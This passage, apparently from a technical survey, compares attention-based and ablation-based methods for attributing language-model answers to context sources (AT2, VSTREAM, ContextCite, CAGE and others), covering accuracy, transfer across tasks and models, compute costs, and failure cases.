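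Attention masking may also be an unusually easy kind of removal for attention to predict. Suppose a head gives token i the weight aᵢ, the token's value vector is vᵢ, and the head's output is o. Masking the token makes the other weights grow in proportion until they again sum to one. If nothing else has changed, the output falls by

(aᵢ / (1 − aᵢ)) × (vᵢ − o)

For small weights, this is nearly proportional to aᵢ. If no head at any position gives the token any weight, masking it has no effect, though deleting its text could still change the answer by moving later tokens to new positions. Some agreement between attention and masking is therefore built in, but it isn't enough to produce good predictions, since average attention uses the same weights and often predicts badly.

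A stronger test would keep the trained coefficients and measure the top-5 drop after deleting the text instead of masking it. If the drop remained close to that of a surrogate fitted to deletions, the concern about masking would largely disappear. The HotpotQA experiment partly does this, because it gave the model a shortened context and let it write a new answer. But it measured whether the new answer was correct, not what the first answer depended on.

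Success on ablations also doesn't imply agreement with people's judgements. Kang and colleagues compared their maps for Qwen3-VL with outlines of objects in three sets of photographs. They divided the area shared by the map and the outline by the total area the two cover, so 1 is a perfect match. VSTREAM scored 0.24 to 0.27 and average attention 0.19 to 0.23, a far smaller difference than in LDS. This needn't be a fault in VSTREAM, since a model may use only part of an object, but it means users can't judge from the LDS whether the highlighted area will look right.

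### Tests by other groups

No other group seems to have published a test of how well AT2 itself predicts ablation effects. Wang and colleagues included AT2 in their tests of AttnTrace but scored it only on how well it found planted passages. VSTREAM comes closest to a replication, with a different group applying the same idea to other models and to images. That group also found that learned coefficients did much better than an average, though its tests used the same kind of masking.

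Other evaluations more often use ContextCite as their ablation-based method, and many of them measure something other than the effects of removal. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) checks whether the top-scored sentence is the one the dataset marks as the correct source. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) uses labelled records of AI agents' actions, with 1,041 questions held out for testing. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tests whether four methods, including ContextCite, can distinguish what a model took from its context and what it had learned in training. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces sources through long conversations with agents, reports that attention was better than ContextCite at locating a source within a turn of the conversation. Results like these can show that attention is useful for finding sources,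 but they can't confirm AT2's predictions of ablation effects.

Some independent evidence about attention comes from a different kind of removal. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B by replacing tokens' input vectors with zeros, which leaves the positions in place for the model to attend to. They measured how far the probability of the correct next token fell when they zeroed the highest-scored tokens, and how much of it remained when they kept only those tokens. A combined score is higher for methods that do well on both measures.

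On SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a paragraph, average attention scored 72.4. The paper's own method, which needs a backward pass, scored 74.8, while integrated gradients scored 61.6 and a random baseline 1.8. On film reviews from IMDb, average attention scored only 11.5, compared with 30.2 for the paper's method. Masking therefore doesn't fully explain why attention can predict the effects of removal, at least when the answer is in a short passage. But how average attention compares with other methods can vary widely between tasks, even on the same model.

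## Transfer to new tasks, sources and models

Training the coefficients once saves work only if they stay useful when a user applies them to a new kind of task, scores whole passages instead of single tokens, or switches to a newer model. They transfer well to sources of a different size and less predictably to new tasks. They will probably fail on an unrelated model.

### New tasks

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared two versions of AT2 in each of their tests. They trained the task-specific version on the training portion of the test's dataset, and the general version on Dolly 15k or, for the reasoning model, on AGIEval's exam problems. The two performed about equally well, although a loss of a few hundredths would be easy to miss in the paper's charts.

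The Dolly examples were quite similar to the tests, which also ask for summaries and answers based on a supplied text. The prompts for Dolly 15k, CNN DailyMail and Natural Questions all put the context before the query. However, the Dolly prompts had at most 10,000 characters, while the Natural Questions articles had up to 20,000.

The change was bigger for the reasoning model. Its general coefficients came from multiple-choice problems with a correct answer, while one of its test sets contains opinion questions, such as how important it is that religious minorities can practise freely. But the answer condenses the reasoning before it in both cases, so the same heads may be useful.

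In a stricter test of VSTREAM, Kang and colleagues trained a separate set of coefficients for Qwen3-VL on each of their five kinds of task, then evaluated each set on all five. The table gives the LDS, with the untrained average for comparison.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Documents | Code | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Science | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
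| Documents | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Code | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Photographs | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| All five | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Nothing (average attention) | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

The coefficients had an LDS of 0.70 to 0.74 on the kind of task they were fitted on and 0.53 to 0.65 on other kinds. For the other three models, the ranges were 0.65 to 0.75 and 0.49 to 0.63.

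Kang and colleagues report that, for most pairs of tasks, coefficients trained on one task and tested on the other keep 75 to 90 per cent of the original performance. For example, coefficients trained on mathematics have an LDS of 0.54 on documents, which is 77 per cent of the 0.70 from training on documents. But this percentage is measured from zero, and average attention reaches 0.42 on documents without any training. Training on documents adds 0.28 to that, while training on mathematics adds only 0.12, or 43 per cent as much.

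Over all twenty pairs of different tasks, the transferred coefficients keep on average 81 per cent of the LDS but only 58 per cent of the gain over average attention. For the top-5 drop, the figures are 71 and 54 per cent. These shares are approximate because VSTREAM and the baseline also treat large regions differently. Every transferred set beat average attention by at least 0.12 in LDS.

Kang and colleagues attribute the differences between pairs to how similar the images look. They say that mathematics and science transfer well to each other because both use diagrams, and that documents are a harder target because their text is dense. The table doesn't support the claim about documents, since the LDS on documents, averaged over the four other training sets, is 0.58, about the same as on mathematics, science or code.

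Transfer is best between documents and photographs, even though they look very different. This may be because both datasets include many questions, such as what the page number is or whether a boy's hat is wet, that the model can answer by finding one thing in the image.

### Why mixed training helps

Coefficients trained on all five kinds of task had an average LDS of 0.72, the same as the average for specialised coefficients on their own tasks. They did slightly worse on code and photographs and slightly better on mathematics and documents. One set of coefficients works about as well for all five kinds of task, so the losses in the table don't arise because each task needs different coefficients. This result doesn't test transfer to a new task, because the training data included every kind of task in the test.

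A more likely explanation is that a narrow training set doesn't contain enough information to choose between coefficients. Suppose that, in geometry diagrams, heads E and F both give the important region 0.4 of their attention and every other region 0.1. Training on diagrams can't distinguish the two heads, so it leaves their coefficients equal. In documents, E still gives the important region 0.4 and the others 0.1, but F gives the important region 0.1 and the page header 0.5. The average of the two heads is then 0.25 for the important region and 0.3 for the header, so the header ranks above the important region. Training on both kinds of image would shift the weight to E without reducing accuracy on diagrams.

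This may also explain why AT2 seemed to transfer better than VSTREAM. Dolly 15k is a mixture of tasks, so training AT2 on it is more like training VSTREAM on all five tasks than on one. A closer comparison would be to train AT2 only on news summaries and test it on HotpotQA. The tasks may also differ less in AT2's tests than in VSTREAM's. In AT2's tests, the model always reads text in a similar layout, while VSTREAM's range from photographs to charts that the model has to reproduce in code. The existing results aren't enough to tell these two explanations apart.

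The best test of VSTREAM on unfamiliar material used VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans and X-rays. Without retraining, VSTREAM had an LDS of 0.67, compared with 0.41 for average attention. VSTREAM's score was 0.03 to 0.05 below its averages on the original five kinds of task. AttnLRP and TAM, which have no coefficients to transfer, fell by similar amounts, so the radiology questions were probably harder for every method. VSTREAM also lost its small lead in top-5 drop, scoring 0.84 to TAM's 0.88.

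Kang and colleagues say that the coefficients in this test were trained only on "natural images". If they mean photographs alone, the result is surprisingly good, because the coefficients trained on photographs had an LDS of only 0.57 to 0.64 on the other four kinds of task. If they mean the full mixture, the result is further evidence that varied training data help.

### From tokens to sentences and passages

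Cohen-Wang and colleagues used coefficients learned from single tokens to score sentences and, in HotpotQA, whole passages. AT2 performed well on sentences even though the surrogates it was compared with had been fitted directly to sentence ablations.

This is possible because AT2 scores a sentence by summing its tokens' scores, so larger sources don't require new coefficients. However, the measured effects may not add up in the same way. Suppose that hiding either of two sentences removes one unit of support for an answer. One sentence contains a fact in a single token, and the other contains a code of five tokens, all of which the model needs. The single token has a Banzhaf value of 1, but each token of the code matters only when the other four are present, which happens in one random ablation out of 16. The code's five Banzhaf values add up to 5/16, or about 0.31, so summing exact token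 scores would rank its sentence far too low.

AT2 may avoid some of this error because it can't fit a separate score to each token. If the same heads attend to both facts, and the code's five tokens together receive as much attention as the single token, the two sentences get the same score.

Another risk is that small amounts of attention add up in long sentences. Suppose a head gives one informative token 0.05 of its attention and every other token 0.002. A ten-token sentence containing the informative token gets a total of 0.068, but a 40-token sentence without it gets 0.08, so the irrelevant sentence ranks higher even though the head ranks the informative token first.

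Training on tokens partly guards against this, because each prediction is already a sum over about half of the context. In a context of 400 tokens, hiding each with probability 1/2 gives the summed background attention a standard deviation of 0.02, only slightly less than the 0.025 from keeping or hiding the informative token. The background therefore noticeably weakens the correlation with the measured logits, and training favours heads with less of it.

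### From one model to another

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini both have 32 layers of 32 heads, so a program could apply the coefficients for one model to the other without an error. The resulting scores would probably be poor, because the heads within a layer have no natural order. Swapping heads 4 and 9 in a layer, along with all their parameters, would not change the model's outputs. Which head learns which function depends on the random initialization.

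If the copied coefficients land on unrelated heads, as though someone had shuffled them, the expected score of a source is

(average coefficient) × Σ Aₗₕ(s), summed over every l and h

which is average attention multiplied by a constant. Any single copy adds random errors to this, so copying the coefficients should typically do no better than average attention.

Kang and colleagues say that transfer between models requires the same numbers of layers and heads, and useful heads at similar depths. Their four models all have their largest coefficients in the early to middle layers. But similar depth isn't enough, because the useful heads could be in different positions within each layer. Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B also have their large coefficients at different depths.

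The "Cross-Model Generalization" appendix of the VSTREAM paper repeats the test across tasks on three more models, each with its own coefficients, so it doesn't test transfer between models. Kang and colleagues consider such transfer impractical without retraining, which means running a new set of ablations for every model.

Coefficients are more likely to transfer between two models fine-tuned from the same base. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's parameters, so a given head, such as head 4 in layer 19, starts with the same function in both models and may keep it. Such transfer would be useful because developers often make many versions of one model. The main experiments on AT2 and VSTREAM don't test it, since they use each set of coefficients only on the model it was trained for. One could test it by applying the coefficients for Llama-3.1-8B to a fine-tuned version and comparing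 their LDS with that of coefficients trained for that version.

### Indirect evidence from ExpNet

ExpNet offers indirect evidence on transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model. Mihaila fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each of three tasks, trained ExpNet on attention from two of the copies, and tested it on the third. The test therefore involved both a new task and a differently fine-tuned model.

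On film reviews, ExpNet had an F1 score of 0.398, compared with 0.350 for the next best method. On ungrammatical sentences, ExpNet scored 0.468, but marking words at random scored 0.387, higher than every method except ExpNet. The 95 per cent confidence interval for ExpNet's score extends down to 0.389, so its lead over chance is uncertain. Most of the other methods had to mark 15 word pieces per sentence. That may be most of a short sentence, which would explain why they all scored between 0.32 and 0.36.

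A fairer comparison ignores the number of marked words and measures how often a method scores an important word piece above an unimportant one. Chance on this measure is 0.5, and ExpNet scored above 0.7 on all three tasks. It was the best method on film reviews, but some gradient-based methods did slightly better on the other two tasks. Attention therefore still helped identify important words after the change of task and model, but a learned combination of heads did not consistently rank them better than methods that need no training.

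Attention also transferred better than the model's *hidden states*, the vectors it computes for each token. A version of ExpNet that used only hidden states scored 0.198 on ungrammatical sentences, and adding hidden states to the attention inputs lowered the score on all three tasks. This may be because the network relies on details in the hidden states that are specific to the training tasks.

However, the most useful attention weights varied by task. A version that used only the attention from each word piece to BERT's special token scored 0.269 on film reviews, barely above the 0.258 for random marking. On hateful posts, it scored 0.503, better than the full network's 0.473. All these scores measure agreement with human or AI-assisted labels, so they can't show whether coefficients trained on ablations would still work after fine-tuning.

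### Heads that change during an answer

AT2 uses the same coefficient for a head throughout an answer, but the heads that retrieve information can change from one token to the next. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the needle test for retrieval heads with a random code in the needle. They counted a head as active at each step where it attended most to the needle token the model was copying.

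In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads were active at each step, but 238 were active at least once. The overlap between consecutive steps (the number of heads active in both, divided by the number active in either) averaged 0.28. At that ratio, two steps with 13 active heads each would share about six.

Lin and colleagues then switched off the heads that were active at each step, which damaged the model's answers much more than switching off a similar number of the heads that copied most often overall. They found the same pattern on HotpotQA, where they identified heads by how much attention each gave to the supporting facts.

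AT2 can accommodate some of these changes because a head's contribution to a score is its coefficient multiplied by its attention, and the attention can change at every token even though the coefficient is fixed. Suppose one head finds the source of the first word in an answer and another finds the source of the second. Equal coefficients can give both sources high scores, provided that neither head attends strongly to something irrelevant when that head isn't needed. A fixed coefficient causes errors when a head's attention is a good guide at one step but misleading at another.

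The yes-or-no definition also exaggerates the changes. A head that gives 0.30 of its attention to the right token and 0.29 to the first token of the text counts as active. If the two weights swap, the head counts as inactive, although AT2's features would hardly change.

Lin and colleagues compared fixed and changing heads more directly by using the attention of five heads to decide which parts of the context a model could see while answering HotpotQA questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, the answers had an F1 score of about 0.37 when the five heads were random, 0.51 when they were a fixed set of retrieval heads, and 0.56 when a small network used the model's hidden state to choose the heads again at each retrieval step. The fixed set therefore gave about three quarters of the changing heads' improvement over random heads.

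Changing the heads also helped on three of the other four models, by 0.02 or less, but the fixed set did better on Llama-3.2-3B, scoring 0.54 against 0.50. Letting AT2's coefficients vary with the hidden state might improve its scores, but these results suggest the improvement would often be small. AT2 also has less to gain than a method limited to five heads, because it already combines the attention of all the heads.

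## The cost of training and of each attribution

A learned predictor moves most of the computation for attribution into training, which has to happen once for each model. Whether this saves computation overall depends on how many answers people attribute before switching to another model.

### The training budget

Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that training AT2 takes roughly 64,000 forward passes (32 ablations for each of 2,000 examples), not counting the work of writing the answers. If a model keeps its earlier results in memory, writing an answer takes about as much arithmetic as reading it, so the answers add little arithmetic to the total. Writing takes longer, though, because the model has to finish each token before it starts the next. The delay is modest for answers based on supplied texts, which were limited to 512 tokens, and larger for the reasoning model, which could write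 up to 4,096.

Long answers also have an advantage, because one set of 32 passes supplies training data for all of their sentences.

Kang and colleagues report that training VSTREAM with the same counts took about 4.5 hours on one GPU. They say fitting the coefficients takes less than an hour, so the 4.5 hours presumably include the ablations, at about a quarter of a second each or less. The total probably doesn't include writing the reasoning. If each trace had 2,000 tokens, the length used in their cost estimate, the GPU would have to write about 250 tokens per second just to finish the traces in 4.5 hours, leaving no time for ablations. They also kept only examples with correct answers, so they must have started with more than 2,000 examples. Repeating the whole process would therefore probably take longer than 4.5 hours.

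A smaller training set may be enough. The table shows how VSTREAM's performance depends on the number of examples, relative to training on 10,000.

| Training examples | Forward passes for ablations | Share of best performance | Share of the gain over average attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,200 | 65% | 23% |
| 500 | 16,000 | 82% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 95% | 90% |
| 2,000 | 64,000 | 99% | 97% |
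| 5,000 | 160,000 | 99% | 98% |

The last column is a rough estimate. It assumes that the percentages refer to the LDS on Qwen3-VL, where average attention without training reaches about 55 per cent of the best score. If so, training on 100 examples improves the score much less than the 65 per cent suggests, but 1,000 examples provide most of the benefit with half the usual training.

### When training pays for itself

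Suppose that training takes T forward passes, each later attribution takes c, and a per-example surrogate takes n passes for every answer. Training has then paid for itself after

T / (n − c)

answers. If T is 64,000 and c is 0.5, this is about 2,000 answers when the surrogate uses 32 ablations, 500 when it uses 128, and 250 when it uses 256. With 32 ablations, the break-even point is close to the number of training examples, because each example costs as much as one surrogate.

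The number of answers AT2 must attribute to make up for its training compute depends on whether the sources are tokens or sentences. For single tokens, a surrogate fitted to 32 ablations gives very noisy scores. Matching AT2 may take 256 ablations, so AT2 breaks even early. For sentences, 32 ablations often work well, so 2,000 answers is a more realistic break-even point.

The formula also assumes that every pass takes the same amount of compute, but passes over longer contexts take more. Suppose the training examples have 1,000 tokens each and the user's documents have 10,000. Each of the user's ablations then takes at least ten times as much compute as a training ablation, so AT2 breaks even after 200 answers or fewer instead of 2,000. AT2 has this advantage only if coefficients trained on short contexts still work on long ones.

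The coefficients don't carry over to an unrelated model, so AT2 has to be trained again for each new model, and it saves passes only if that model is used for enough answers. A team that compares 20 models on 500 answers each would need 1.28 million passes to train AT2 for all of them. Surrogates would take 320,000 passes with 32 ablations, a quarter as many, or 2.56 million with 256 ablations, twice as many. A company that replaces its model every month would have to attribute about 2,000 answers a month for AT2 to match the number of passes taken by surrogates with 32 ablations.

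People who use a model with released coefficients don't have to train anything. Cohen-Wang's AT2 software also includes the scripts that produced those coefficients.

Waiting time can also justify training. With a surrogate, a reader who asks where a sentence came from has to wait for at least 32 passes, although a large enough GPU can run many of them at once. A service designed to show sources immediately might train AT2 even if it never reaches the break-even point. Waiting time doesn't matter for an overnight audit, so the choice there depends only on the total computation.

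### The time for each answer

Cohen-Wang and colleagues timed AT2 with Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA questions, using one A100 data-centre GPU. Even when AT2 had to recompute the attention weights, it took less than half as long as one forward pass and an eighth as long as one backward pass, which computes gradients.

These ratios imply that a backward pass took less than four times as long as a forward pass. Training AT2 therefore takes at least as long as 16,000 backward passes, so it needs many more attributions to make up its training time against gradients than against surrogates. But gradients were less accurate in the same tests, and a gradient method needs a separate backward pass for each sentence it explains.

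For VSTREAM, Kang and colleagues measured the time to attribute ten tokens of reasoning. The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL.

| Method | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.020 |
| VSTREAM | 0.024 |
| TAM | 1.90 |
| AttnLRP | 2.60 |
| InputGrad | 2.80 |

At these rates, a trace of 2,000 tokens would take about 5 seconds with VSTREAM and nearly 9 minutes with AttnLRP. VSTREAM takes only 0.004 seconds longer than average attention, so collecting and averaging the attention weights takes up most of its time.

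Some of the speed gap between VSTREAM and the slower methods probably comes from the software. TAM needs no backward pass, yet it took about 80 times as long as VSTREAM. Kang and colleagues also found that direct ablation was faster than the gradient methods, although by their count ablation needs about 50 forward passes, while a gradient method needs one forward and one backward pass. The measurements show that VSTREAM is fast enough to use while the model writes, but better implementations of the slower methods might narrow the gap.

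VSTREAM also computes the scores for each reasoning step in a second process while the model writes the next step, so the user doesn't notice the delay. The GPU still does the extra work, which could slow down other requests on a busy server.

The computation needed for scoring depends on the model's numbers of layers and heads. Larger models usually have more of both, so Kang and colleagues overstate slightly when they say that the computation doesn't depend on model size and that the method is equally efficient for models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Scoring takes little computation anyway. For 2,000 tokens of reasoning, 50 regions and 784 heads, scoring every token separately takes about 78 million multiplications, while a model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 7 billion to process a single token.

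### Why AT2 often has to recompute attention

A model computes attention weights whenever it runs, but the software may not keep them. Many systems use FlashAttention, a faster way of computing the output of an attention head. In the notation used for attention masking, that output is

Σ exp(rᵢ) vᵢ / Σ exp(rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the raw score of token i and vᵢ is its value vector. FlashAttention goes through the context in blocks and keeps running totals of the two sums. Once it has added a block to the totals, it no longer needs that block's scores and discards them. The result is the same as with ordinary attention, but the full matrix of weights is never in memory for AT2 to read.

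AT2 can recompute the attention weights it needs from the model's hidden states. This takes less time than a forward pass because AT2 computes only the attention from the target's tokens and skips the rest of each layer. If the software also discarded the hidden states, AT2 needs another forward pass to recover them, which raises the total to as much as 1.5 passes, still far fewer than 32.

Saving all the weights would take a lot of memory. For 1,024 heads, an answer of 500 tokens and a context of 10,000 tokens, at two bytes per weight, the total is

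1,024 × 500 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 10 GB

AT2 doesn't use the attention weights between the context's tokens, which would take about another 100 GB, more than the 80 GB of memory on the largest A100.

Even the 10 GB is avoidable, because AT2 needs only the sum of the attention weights over each source. With 100 sentences as the sources, software that adds up the weights as the model writes each token has to keep only about 0.1 GB. But someone then has to choose the sources before the model answers. A user who later wants scores for single words would need the original weights or a new computation.

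Attention weights for images take less memory to store because images usually have fewer tokens. With 256 image tokens and 1,152 heads, the weights for a 2,000-token trace take about 1.2 GB. Kang and colleagues reduce this further by averaging the weights over each reasoning step and, when memory is short, prioritizing layers 11 to 20.

The VSTREAM paper also describes using ordinary attention in the layers that connect text and image, and FlashAttention in the layers that handle only text. It isn't clear how this would work for the paper's four models, which all put image and text tokens into one sequence, so every layer can connect them. FlashAttention would save time only in layers whose attention VSTREAM doesn't use.

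### Access to the model

AT2 needs either the attention weights or the hidden states and parameters that produce them. In practice, users have to run the model themselves, as in the example in Cohen-Wang's documentation, which loads Phi-4-mini onto the user's machine. Most commercial interfaces return only text and sometimes token probabilities, so their users can't run AT2, although the provider could run it and return the scores.

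A per-example surrogate that deletes text needs much less access to the model. It requires only the probability of a given answer under each shortened context. Even this can be unavailable, since an interface may give probabilities for text the model writes but not for text the user supplies.

Some language models replace attention in certain layers with a mechanism that carries a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens. These layers have no separate weight for each token, so AT2 has no features to take from them. AT2 could still fit coefficients for the attention heads in the other layers, but it would miss information that reached the answer only through the layers without attention.

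Training would also need a different kind of ablation, such as deleting the text. Attention masking hides a token from the attention heads but leaves it in the running summary, so the measured effect would be too small. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 only on models with attention in every layer, so their results don't show how accurate it would be on a mixed model.

Another design keeps ordinary attention but limits some layers to a window of recent tokens. A source outside the window always gets a feature of zero from the heads in those layers. Coefficients trained on short contexts, where everything fits inside the window, might rely on these heads even though they give no information about the more distant sources in a long document.

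### Making ablation itself cheaper

People who can't justify training a predictor can instead reduce the compute needed for each ablation. Liaw and colleagues mention three techniques that *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) uses for leave-one-out scores: caching, hierarchical attribution and proxy models.

Caching works because a token's internal representations depend only on the tokens before it. If an ablation removes the 60th of 100 sentences, the model can reuse its results for the first 59. Over a full set of ablations that removes each sentence in turn, this saves about half of the computation on the context. Caching helps much less with the random ablations that ContextCite uses, because each one removes about half of the sentences, and the first removed sentence is usually near the beginning.

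A hierarchical search first removes large parts of the context, then removes smaller pieces of the most influential parts. Suppose a document has 10 paragraphs of 10 sentences. Removing each paragraph in turn takes 10 runs, and removing each sentence of the two most influential paragraphs takes another 20. The total is 30 runs, compared with 100 for removing every sentence in turn. The search can miss a sentence if effects within its paragraph cancel out. If one sentence raises the answer's log-probability by 2 and its neighbour lowers it by 2, removing the whole paragraph may leave the log-probability unchanged.

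A proxy model is a smaller model that stands in for the one under study. Running a model with 1 billion parameters takes about a seventieth of the compute of running one with 70 billion, so 256 ablations on the small model take less compute than four runs of the large one. The small model needs only the text of the answer, so a proxy can also be used for commercial models. But the ablations measure what the small model relies on. If the large model learned a fact in pre-training and the small one didn't, the small model will depend on a passage that the large one hardly needed.

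AT2 can also narrow a search by picking five sources to ablate on the full model. This takes about 5.5 passes, but the search misses any source that AT2 wrongly ranks below fifth.

### Estimating leave-one-out effects by sketching

Liaw and colleagues use an algorithm that estimates every leave-one-out effect without removing every source. They give each source i a number wᵢ between 0 (kept) and 1 (hidden), and multiply exp(rᵢ) by 1 − wᵢ wherever it appears in the attention formula. Setting wᵢ to 1 is the same as masking the source.

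The answer's log-probability becomes a smooth function φ(w), which can be expanded as a Taylor series around the full context. One backward pass gives the first-order terms for all sources at once. Those terms alone can be inaccurate, because slightly reducing a source's influence may have little effect even when removing the source completely has a large one. The higher-order terms correct this, but computing all of them would take far too long.

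The algorithm estimates the terms it needs from random directions, a technique called *sketching*. Suppose there are two sources and

φ(w) = −3w₁² − 2w₁w₂ − 0.5w₂²

Hiding source 1 alone changes φ by −3, and hiding source 2 alone changes it by −0.5. The middle term, an interaction, is nonzero only when both are at least partly hidden. Half the gradient of φ at a point g is (−3g₁ − g₂, −g₁ − 0.5g₂), which is (−4, −1.5) at g = (1, 1) and (−2, −0.5) at g = (1, −1). Multiplying each entry by the matching entry of g gives (−4, −1.5) and (−2, 0.5). The interaction cancels when these two are averaged, leaving the correct answer, (−3, −0.5).

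The real algorithm uses random complex numbers, handles terms of higher order, and directly ablates the sources whose estimates are likely to be least reliable. Each evaluation provides information about every source, as a random ablation does for a surrogate. For an error proportional to ε, the number of evaluations grows in proportion to

√log(1/ε) / ε

and doesn't depend on the length of the context. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm restricted to this kind of evaluation can do better by more than a constant factor.

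The guarantee requires the model to be *stable*, which means that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. If Tᵣ is the array of coefficients of order r, and ‖Tᵣ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, then for every positive B

‖Tᵣ‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ

The error is at most ε × α(4). If α(4) grew with the length of the context, keeping the same error would require more evaluations, and the main advantage would disappear.

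The constants are also large. For ε = 0.01 and a 99 per cent chance of success, the settings in the proof require about 114,000 evaluations. If there are fewer sources than that, the algorithm removes each one in turn. Fewer evaluations may be enough in practice, but each takes more computation than a forward pass because it involves gradients and higher derivatives. The method therefore needs at least as much access to the model as AT2 does, but it needs no training.

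The only experiment so far is very small. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short passages, one of which said that a ceramic coating turns blue when heated, and asked about the colour. They ablated that passage directly, then kept it in the context and used eight random directions to estimate the effects of the other eleven. The estimated coefficients shrank over the first four orders, as stability requires. But the experiment used only one prompt and held its most influential passage fixed, so it can't show whether α(4) stays the same as contexts get longer. Liaw and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that removing all twelve passages one by one might have been faster.

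## Cases where weighted attention and removal disagree

AT2 can do well on average and still make large errors on particular kinds of context. Some of these errors come from adding up scores, others from what attention weights leave out, and others from the ablations used as training data.

### Facts that need each other and facts that repeat each other

Suppose two sources, A and B, matter to an answer. In one context, the model needs both because A names a film's director and B gives that director's birthplace. In another, A and B are copies of the same fact. The table gives the answer's logit.

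| Sources kept | Model needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 4 |
| A only | 0 | 4 |
| B only | 0 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

As in the earlier case with three sources, the best additive scores are the same in both contexts, here 2 for A and 2 for B. They correctly predict that removing both sources lowers the logit by 4. But removing B alone lowers the logit by 4 when the model needs both facts and has no effect when either is enough.

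Copies cause a further difficulty for AT2, because it reads the attention weights from a single run with the whole context present. Suppose a head gives 0.4 of its attention to each of two copies of a fact, A and B, and the remaining 0.2 to other tokens. Masking A raises B's weight to 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67, so the head's total attention to the fact falls from 0.8 to 0.67. That is a fall of 0.13, compared with the 0.4 one would expect from A's original weight, and nothing in the original weights shows that B's would rise. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list this among AT2's limitations, writing that attention weights capture only the "first-order effects" of ablations and miss interactions between tokens. They add that more accurate attributions may need extra features, which could take more computation.

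They defend additive scores by noting that linear surrogates can reach a high LDS in practice. This is a good defence if the goal is to find the main sources. In HotpotQA, for example, both passages that a question needs should score highly, so pruning keeps both. The defence is weaker as an answer to the problem of interactions. In each column of the table, scores of 2 and 2 have an LDS of 0.82, although every prediction about removing a single source is wrong by 2.

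Ablation can show whether the model needs both sources in a chosen pair or can use either one. Hiding A alone, B alone, and both together takes three extra forward passes. The two individual effects are then subtracted from the joint effect. If the joint effect is 4, the result is 4 − 4 − 4 = −4 when the model needs both sources and 4 − 0 − 0 = 4 when they are copies. Checking every pair among the five top-scored sources would take 15 passes.

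The second copy can also be in the model's parameters, and ablating the context does not remove it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* compared the rankings of sources before and after exposing the model to the material under controlled conditions. On one measure, their consistency was only 0.34 to 0.56. The paper also adapted the attribution methods to tell whether a passage contributed through the context or through the model's existing knowledge, but they did little better than chance.

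### Influence that reaches the answer through other text

Suppose a model is asked where Beth lives, and the context contains "Anna's sister is Beth" and, a few sentences later, "The sister lives in Oslo". While reading, the model may add Beth's identity to its representation of "sister" in the later sentence. When it writes "Oslo", a head might give 0.5 of its attention to the later sentence and only 0.01 to the earlier one. Masking the earlier sentence hides it from every position, including the later "sister", so the model can't add Beth's identity there and becomes much less likely to answer "Oslo".

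AT2 can use only the direct attention of 0.01, because its features leave out the attention between context tokens. A large coefficient on some head could help if that head reliably gave such sources a little direct attention, but it would also magnify the head's attention to everything else.

Context can also influence a model's answer through the model's written reasoning. Suppose a prompt gives the price of a pen as 3 dollars, and the model writes "Four pens cost 12 dollars" and then "The answer is 12". If the reasoning stays fixed, hiding the price barely affects the last sentence, as in the "He is 34 years old" example. A low AT2 score for the price then correctly predicts the ablation effect, but it doesn't show that the 12 came from the price.

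Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace such influence with a framework called CAGE. It takes any method that scores how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, whether from the prompt or from the response. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the scores for each generated sentence so that they sum to one. If A is the table of these shares and I is the identity matrix, the total influence along all paths is

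A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

The series stops after finitely many terms because influence only runs forwards through the text.

In the pen example, suppose the reasoning sentence takes 0.9 of its influence from the price and 0.1 from a sentence with the shop's address. The answer takes 0.8 from the reasoning sentence, 0.05 from the price and 0.15 from the address. Someone who looked only at direct influence from the prompt would rank the address above the price. CAGE gives the price 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.77 and the address 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.23.

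Walker and Ewetz added this tracing to five existing methods on four models. They removed prompt sentences in order of score and measured how quickly the output's probability fell. Tracing improved the results in all 120 comparisons, by 11 to 16 per cent on average. In 17 of 20 comparisons on maths problems padded with irrelevant sentences, it also gave each necessary sentence a fairer share of the credit.

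The one method that used attention multiplies it by a gradient-based score. Its coverage score changed by less than 0.03 on three of the four models, while the score of a method based on removing sentences rose by 0.18 to 0.25 on all four. Scaling each sentence's scores to sum to one overstates the prompt's influence when the model writes a reasoning sentence almost entirely from memory, because that sentence still passes a full unit of influence back to the prompt.

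*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents VTRACE, which applies a similar sum over paths to vision-language models. Suppose ten words of reasoning each take 0.1 of their influence from an image region, and each contributes 0.08 to the answer. Each path carries 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008, but the ten together carry 0.08. In one of the paper's examples, an officer's cap ranked 164th among 176 image patches by direct attribution, 51st along the strongest path and 2nd over all paths.

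Across six benchmarks, VTRACE improved the mean score by 18 per cent in a test that removes the top-ranked tokens and by 7 per cent in one that restores them. Tracing may not account for all of the improvement, because the method also rebalances the scores of image and text tokens.

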